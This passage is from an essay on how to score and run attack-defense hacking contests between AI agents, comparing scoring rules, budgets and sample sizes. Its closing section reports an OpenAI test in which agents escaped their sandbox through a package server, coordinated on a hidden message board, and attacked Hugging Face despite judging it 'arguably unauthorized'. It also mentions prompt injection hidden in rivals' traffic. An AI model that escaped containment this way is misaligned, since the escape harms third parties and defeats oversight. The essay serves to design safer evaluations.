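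$$A = 50\cdot\tfrac{37}{37} + 50\cdot\tfrac{2}{17} \approx 56, \qquad B = 50\cdot\tfrac{32}{37} \approx 43, \qquad C = 50\cdot\tfrac{17}{17} = 50, \qquad D = 0$$

If victims can't read their traffic, B has nothing to copy and never attacks. A still steals 37 flags, but it now also collects 18 defense points and scores 100. C collects 17 of a possible 18 defense points and scores 47. A plays identically in both games, but its score nearly doubles because B has no traffic to read.

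The ranking also depends on how the score is weighted. With visible traffic, C beats A if attack counts for less than 47 percent of the score, so C would rank first among attack agents even though it never attacks. If attack counts for more than 54 percent, B ranks above C.

A zero-sum version needs more assumptions because the published rules leave some details open. Each agent starts with 417 points on the service, as in LegitBS's 2014 game. With four agents, the penalties in Genovese's slides are 3 points for a stolen flag and 6 for a failed availability check. Agents that steal the same flag split the 3 points equally, in fractions if necessary, and all agents with working copies split the 6. Nobody can steal from a broken copy. The organizers don't test patches, so D's patch goes live in tick 4 and its service stays down to the end.

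A gains 46 points, C gains 31, B gains 28 and D loses 105. D's fines give each of the others 34 points. Without the fines, A would be up 12, C down 3 and B down 6. If the organizers refuse D's patch and keep the other zero-sum rules, A gains 39, B gains 18, C loses 3 and D loses 54. C does the same in both versions, but it drops from second place to third because the organizers stopped D from breaking its own service.

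The final of the machine contest scored each entrant by multiplying three terms: availability, security and evaluation. The evaluation term was 1 plus the share of rivals the entrant broke into. In Price and colleagues' version, a single successful attack by any rival halved the security term. The last row of the table uses that rule. It assumes D's broken patch is live and leaves out the round of downtime that the contest imposed for each replacement.

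| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled 50/50, patches tested, traffic visible | 56 | 43 | 50 | 0 | A |
| Scaled 50/50, patches tested, traffic hidden | 100 | 0 | 47 | 0 | A |
| Scaled 50/50, patches untested, traffic visible | 56 | 40 | 50 | 50 | A |
| Zero-sum with downtime fines, traffic visible | +46 | +28 | +31 | −105 | A |
| Zero-sum with downtime fines, traffic hidden | +94 | −20 | +31 | −105 | A |
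| Machine contest's product, traffic visible | 3,200 | 2,733 | 3,900 | 500 | C |

The third row shows why organizers have to test patches or deduct points for downtime. Otherwise, D's broken service can't lose a flag, and D ties with the agent that repaired its service. The product rule favors C because it awards points for every tick in which a working service resists attack. A round of downtime would cut C's score by at most 200 points, and C would still win.

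### Why half-value flags don't restrain a lone attacker

The Order of the Overflow counted a flag stolen through the stealth port as half a point. If A sends every attack that way, its 37 flags are worth 18.5 points. Nobody else has any attack points, so 18.5 is the highest total and A still gets the full 50 for attack. B can't see the attacks, so A finishes with 100 instead of the 56 it gets by attacking openly.

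The halving can help A's rivals without hurting A. Suppose B finds the flaw independently and attacks A and D openly from tick 12, which earns it 18 flags. A still has the highest count, 18.5 after halving, and gets the full 50 attack points. B gets 48.6, twice the 24.3 it would get if A's flags counted in full. A would lose attack points only if B started at least one tick earlier, which would give B 20 or more flags.

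Dividing by a fixed number instead of the best count restores the penalty. The Order's 2021 floor of 100 on the best count had this effect when every count was below that. With that floor, A would score 19.5 in the open and 18.25 hidden, so it would have to decide whether keeping B from scoring was worth losing 1.25 points.

### Choosing the opponents

Human opponents give a result that people outside the field can understand. The program Mayhem finished last in the 2016 finals with 72,047 points, while the human team above it had 73,368 and the winner had 113,555. LegitBS adds that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, which its placing doesn't show. But finalists are hard to assemble and tire quickly, and they can't play the same game afresh against another agent.

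A cheaper option is to have the same people play against every entrant. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition does this with professional attackers, who in 2026 faced both the student teams and the all-Claude team. According to qweary, the all-Claude team ran 30 to 40 agents, and the organizers scored it like any other team. A trial of attack agents could reverse the roles, with one group of human defenders facing every agent.

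Agents can play each other as often as the budget allows, but their scores then show only who beat whom, and similar agents may tie. Twelve of the 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran between copies of one model were draws. Collusion is also a risk. Price and colleagues worried that a team in the open qualifier might register fake teams whose attacks it already knew how to stop. In the toy game, A's developer could enter a fifth agent with the known flaw repaired and a back door that only A can use. A would gain 20 flags, and B's attack score would fall from 43 to 28 although B had played just as well. The simplest safeguard is to allow one entry per developer.

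The third option is a reference team that plays the same way in every trial. The simplest reference does nothing. Fuzyll calculated that in the 2016 machine contest an idle entrant would have scored 258,500 points and a perfect one 568,800. Mayhem won with 270,042, so its lead over an idle entrant was only about 2 percent of the maximum, which the ranking alone does not show. Mayhem had itself been idle for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds because its data was arriving too slowly.

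A reference attacker would also test patches that no entrant manages to attack. Competitors exploited only 20 of the 82 programs in the machine contest's final, so most patches were never tested against a working exploit. The designers had used their own exploits in the qualifier, but dropped them from the final because they expected most to fail once the programs changed. They later thought that keeping these exploits might have given teams more reason to defend. Fuzyll also attributes the idle entrant's good score to the lack of these exploits.

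A trial should probably use all of this except the human teams. The agents would play each other, alongside an idle copy and a script that runs the organizers' exploit starting at a set tick. The script has to change between trials, or developers will tune their agents to it.

### Equal budgets and model calls

*CWE-bench* shows how much a budget rule can matter. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents 250 real software projects with planted flaws, without telling them what the flaws were or where to look. Each attempt had a one-hour limit. A patch passed only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and kept the existing functions working.

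| Agent | Passed per attempt | Passed at least once in four | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

With one attempt each, GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek's model by almost seven points. With four each, DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead and costs 16 cents, compared with about $15.50 for GPT-6 Astra. A trial therefore favors cheap models that improve with repetition if every agent gets the same budget, and consistent models if every agent gets the same number of attempts.

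The four-attempt figures slightly overstate every agent's ability, because they count a task as solved if any attempt passed. A finalist also has to work out which of its four patches fixes the vulnerability, and pre-testing shows only which ones keep the service working.

I would limit both money and hours, then run the trial again with four times the money. If the order changes, the organizers should publish both rankings.

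 A single figure for each agent would hide the effect.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model, which decides what the model sees and which tools it can run. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report differences of up to 2.6 times in attack-defense games, depending on how well the model and this software suited each other. To compare models, organizers have to run them all in the same software, which may suit one of them better. If they want to compare finished agents instead, they can let developers choose the software, but they can't then credit the model with the result.

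Organizers also have to decide whether agents may call their models during play. Without calls, each agent has to prepare its scripts in advance and can't react to a rival's patch or a new attack in its traffic. Allowing calls tests the agent properly, but an agent can then lose flags because its provider is slow or unavailable. The provider's safety filters may also block help with an attack. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which is right for measuring what the public can do with a model but not for measuring how capable the model is. Organizers should state whether the filters were on and count refusals separately.

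Anything an agent reads from a rival, including recorded traffic and public patches, could also contain instructions aimed at its model. One team used a similar trick in the earlier machine contest, putting a fake flaw in most of its replacement programs. The flaw looked easy to exploit but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Resisting hidden instructions is part of playing against an opponent, so it makes more sense for organizers to allow them inside the game and log them than to ban them.

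### How many games, on which services

One game is not enough to rank agents whose results vary from run to run. In *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra passed some but not all of its four attempts on 44 of the 250 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 92.

Suppose one agent really beats another in 60 percent of the games that have a winner. A trial needs about 190 such games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That means playing about 400 games in total if draws are as common as in Balassone and colleagues' study. If the stronger agent wins 75 percent of decisive games, the trial needs only about 30 of them. Most trials will therefore be able to tell strong agents from weak ones but not to rank the top few.

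Playing 400 games on one service wouldn't help much, because the result would apply only to that service. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led outright in three of the ten classes of weakness, Gemini 4 Argon led in two and Muse Wonder in one, and the remaining class was a tie. An organizer who prefers one class of weakness can therefore unintentionally decide the winner. Playing a few games on each of many services, with agents swapping starting positions, ranks them more fairly.

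The services should be new, since an agent may remember the flaws in old ones, but building them takes a lot of work. Legitimate Business Syndicate's members spent a "ridiculous amount" of their own time building challenges. Planting new flaws in existing open-source programs, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did, takes less work, though an agent that remembers the original program may notice what changed.

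They published 100 of their tasks and kept 150 secret. The agents' pass rates on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average, but Gemini 4 Argon led on the public set while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the secret one. The public tasks were new when the agents took them, so publication can't explain these differences. The change in leader shows how much the top of a ranking can move between two samples of similar tasks. If agents later have a higher pass rate on the public set than on the secret one, they may have learned the public tasks.

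Organizers should also be able to score the same game twice and get the same answer. In the machine contest, Price and colleagues took all randomness in the programs and attacks from a generator with a known starting value. Service response times varied so much that they advise against scoring them. In 2016, LegitBS discovered that its system had not been rerunning submitted attacks in later rounds, although it had told some teams it would. Because it had kept the attacks, it could replay the game after the contest and correct the scores. Storing each agent's submissions makes the scoring repeatable even though the agent may play differently next time.

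### Reporting more than a total

A total of 43 for B and 50 for C says little about what either agent can do. The toy game with tested patches and visible traffic could be reported like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from original exploits | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags from replays | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| First theft | tick 3 | tick 5 | none | none |
| Correct patches | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
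| Refused patches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Availability if patches go live untested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Anyone who wants to know which agent can find a new flaw needs only the first row.

To separate original attacks from replays, the organizers have to record which traffic each agent received and when. An attack that closely matches something the agent had already seen is a replay. Many attacks will fall in between, because an agent can work out a rival's method and rewrite it. The organizers can avoid arguing over those cases by running the same service again with a fresh copy of the agent and no traffic. Agent B scores 43 with traffic and nothing without it, so its whole score depends on other agents' work.

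A ranking should report time to first theft in minutes and in money spent rather than in ticks, since ticks vary in length. The count should start when the agent receives the service.

Correct patches are the hardest item to count. A stolen flag proves that an attack worked, but a patch that has survived may have faced only weak attacks. After the game, the organizers can test every patch with the exploits from all matches, plus their own exploits and functional tests that the agents haven't seen. These tests can still miss a flaw that nobody found, so a trial will usually measure attack more accurately than defense.

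Organizers should publish in advance exactly how they will measure performance. In the machine contest, the organizers instead let teams probe test systems, partly to stop them from gaming the score, and some teams modeled the penalties incorrectly. Even with clear rules, teams can find unexpected tactics. One team wrote attacks that stole the secret and then kept the victim's processor busy, which could slow its other services and lower their scores. Separate availability figures for each service would help organizers spot this.

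### What a high score leaves out

In an attack-defense game, each agent has a copy of the target, knows where the rivals' copies are, and knows that the target has a flaw. Somebody breaking into a real organization has to find a way in first, perhaps through a stolen password or a forgotten server, and may find no flaw at all. The first machine an intruder breaks into is also seldom the one they want. In the game, the flag is on the machine the agent breaks into, so a high score is no evidence that the agent can move through a network.

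The format doesn't reward hiding from people who are watching, either. The stealth port hides traffic by rule, so using it takes no skill. In the machine contest, a team could attack each rival's service ten times a round and lose nothing when an attack failed. A few teams launched generic attacks when they had no real exploit. One of them just guessed at the secret and was right once. Price and colleagues point out that such noise could also hide the real attacks. In a company with security staff, hundreds of failed attacks would be more likely to raise an alarm.

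The points also don't measure absolute ability. Without A in the toy game, nobody steals a flag and the other three agents all score zero, including C, whose patch is as good as before. This year's winner could score lower than last year's and still be the better agent, if the other agents have improved even more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses tests that are closer to a real intrusion. An agent has to carry out an attack of many steps on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The network can stay the same for every model, so AISI can compare models that never play each other. OpenAI (2026) reproduces a chart that uses this method to compare recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading commercial ones. A range tests movement through a network, which the attack-defense game omits, but nobody in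 it patches the flaw or copies the attack unless the testers add defenders. It is better to use both kinds of test than to substitute one for the other, and neither shows how an agent would fare against a particular company's staff.

### Keeping the agents inside the game

A trial like this puts capable attack agents on a network and tells them to break into machines, possibly with their safety filters off. OpenAI ran a similar test in July 2026, and its agents left the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

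The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a program and retrieve a flag. They had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal OpenAI server that fetched and stored packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left notes for each other on this server, and then found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them. Looking for solutions to the test, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and took over some of its servers.

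An attack-defense trial can't keep its agents fully apart, because they have to reach each other's services. An agent could leave a message in a rival's service, in the traffic it sends or in a public patch. This would be dangerous, and it would also ruin the ranking, because agents that share discoveries no longer earn separate scores. In the 2016 finals, the organizers ran every attack and patch themselves. Running a trial this way would partly solve the problem, because the agents would never touch the machines that hold the flags. However, the trial would be less realistic, because an agent couldn't explore a live target, and messages could still pass through patches and traffic. Organizers could withhold patches and traffic in some games and look for a suspicious drop in performance.

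Each agent should also have its own read-only copy of any software it needs, installed before the game. If it calls a hosted model, the calls should go through a relay that connects only to the model and records every request. The provider's web search and similar tools have to be off, or the agent could use them to reach the internet through the relay.

Rules alone won't contain the agents. In 2013 Legitimate Business Syndicate told players it would congratulate them for breaking out of their restricted accounts, then make them stop. Penalties ranged from a warning to cutting a team's network cable, and human players had reputations to protect. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution."

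Impossible tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An attack-defense service starts with a flaw that the organizers know how to exploit, so the task is possible at first. Once every rival has patched correctly, an agent still told to steal flags has nothing legitimate left to attack, and the scoring server may be the weakest machine it can reach. Organizers should let agents declare a service finished without losing points, and retire services that nobody can break into anymore.

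The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Most already had the correct flag, which they could work out from the benchmark's public code. Some had read the benchmark's paper and believed the grader would also check how they got the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for evidence that OpenAI's version did not require. This strengthens the case for publishing exact scoring rules, although an agent that knows exactly how it is graded can also cheat more easily. In attack-defense, flags are random and change every tick, so agents cannot look up the answer.

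Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers expect security controls alone to fall short as agents improve. Organizers therefore need someone watching the game who has the authority to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people leading the response to a server outage in early July didn't grasp what that meant. They rebuilt the package server, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and internet access again, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm that led to the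 discovery until July 19.

A trial should stop as soon as an agent connects to anything outside the game network, and it should stay stopped until the organizers know how the agent did so. The interrupted game shouldn't count toward the ranking, even if that agent was winning.
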